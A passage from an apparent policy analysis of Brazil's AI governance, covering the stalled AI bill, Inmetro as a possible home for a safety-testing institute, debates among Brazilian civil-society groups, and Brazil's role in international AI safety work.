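President Lula's government sent Congress its own bill on the SIA on 8 December 2025. ANPD would lead the system, according to *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026), a document from the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB Nacional. Article 3 of the bill would also let federal bodies support infrastructure for safety evaluation. That could allow Brazil to build some testing capacity without creating a separate institute.

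Bill 2338 then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. On 9 June, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reported that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had delayed the vote because deputies were still drafting their version and needed to talk to the Senate. By mid-July Congress had put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill and 37 attached proposals, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

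Inmetro, the national metrology institute, could supply much of the practical experience a Brazilian AI safety institute would need. It writes technical regulations for products and coordinates a network of accredited laboratories and inspectors. Inspectors take samples of goods already on sale, laboratories test them, and the authorities can begin proceedings against a company whose product fails. Inmetro also researches the safety and reliability of AI and recently opened an AI centre, according to CEBRI. Other countries have given similar bodies a role in AI testing. The American safety institute belongs to the national standards agency, and the French institute includes the country's metrology laboratory.

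AI models are harder to test than household appliances, however. Product inspectors check a sample against a fixed requirement, while AI evaluators are still working out what to measure. The network's members have not settled how to test a complete AI system as opposed to the model inside it. Inmetro's laboratories and procedures would give Brazil a start, but the country would still need specialists in advanced models.

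These approaches overlap. ITS Rio and CEBRI want their institute to support the SIA, and some of the people they consulted suggested building it on Inmetro. Data Privacy Brasil also wants regulation, and the longest chapter of its proposals for improving the bill is about the SIA (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025).

### What divides the proposals

Data Privacy Brasil accepts that frontier models pose serious risks, and ITS Rio and CEBRI recognise harms such as discrimination, so their dispute over safety is mainly about priorities. Zanatta's briefing of December 2025 described the risks emphasised at Bletchley as future and highly abstract. The OpenAI incident of the following summer weakened that part of the sociotechnical argument. The case for protecting data workers and elections does not depend on that part and remains strong.

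A testing institute would be of limited use for some of these harms. Evaluating a finished model cannot reveal whether a content moderator received psychological support. Labour inspectors could find out, and lawmakers could require companies to disclose how they treat contractors. Sociotechnical safety therefore needs regulators at least as much as laboratories. This makes Data Privacy Brasil's position similar to that of the SIA's supporters.

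Testing is less obviously valuable for a country without frontier developers. Serious testing requires powerful computers, specialists and access to companies' private data, according to the Indian research that Zanatta cites. Brazil would have little leverage over developers based abroad, and could repeat tests that British or American institutes had already done better.

But Brazilians use these models, and foreign institutes have less reason to check how they behave in Portuguese or during a Brazilian election. Brazil could also test models with downloadable weights without asking the developer for access. Singapore's institute, which develops expertise in local languages, had a budget of about $7.5 million a year, compared with more than $65 million for Britain's, according to the table that CEBRI reproduced. An institute with Singapore's budget would cost less than 1% of the average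 annual spending in Brazil's AI plan. It therefore looks worthwhile for Brazil to set up a small institute that concentrates on Brazilian conditions and borrows methods from others, but not to copy Britain's.

Joining the network could also be hard to reconcile with Brazil's demand for UN leadership. Nearly all the members are wealthy, and they use the network to pursue national aims. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced that the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. But methods that begin as technical advice can later become part of laws and contracts, so a country that stays out may have to follow methods it did not help write.

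That is also a reason to join. The network makes no binding rules, so membership would not contradict the call for UN leadership, and Kenya's membership shows that a developing country can join. Brazil's decision to help found WAICO makes the objection harder to defend, because WAICO is also far from universal. But no Brazilian official is on record making the objection, so it may have played no part in Brazil's absence.

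### Cooperation without membership

Brazil has also worked with other governments on the International AI Safety Report, the scientific report that countries agreed to support at Bletchley. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the report, and André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho sat on its advisory panel as Brazil's nominee. The panel's members comment on drafts, but Bengio and the independent writers decide what the report contains.

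Teresa Ludermir, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Pernambuco, was a senior adviser to the same report, though unlike de Carvalho she was not the government's nominee. She now has a seat on the UN's scientific panel, so she has had a role in both the project that came out of Bletchley and the UN process that Brazil prefers.

The government had a more direct role in preparing the New Delhi summit. Brazil co-chaired the working group on safe and trustworthy AI with Japan, a founding member of the network. According to Data Privacy Brasil's *Civil society open meeting* (2026), the group dealt with international risk governance, standards and evaluation, and its two products by 6 February 2026 were the AI Safety Commons, an open repository, and a guidance note that mentioned red lines and multistakeholder governance.

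Data Privacy Brasil told other campaigners that Brazil was trying to bring risks, development and sovereignty into the discussion of safety, but it still worried that existential risk and autonomous weapons would draw attention away from discrimination, disinformation and decent work. It also complained that civil society had no formal way to participate in the summit, and that the preparations were poorly coordinated with the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue.
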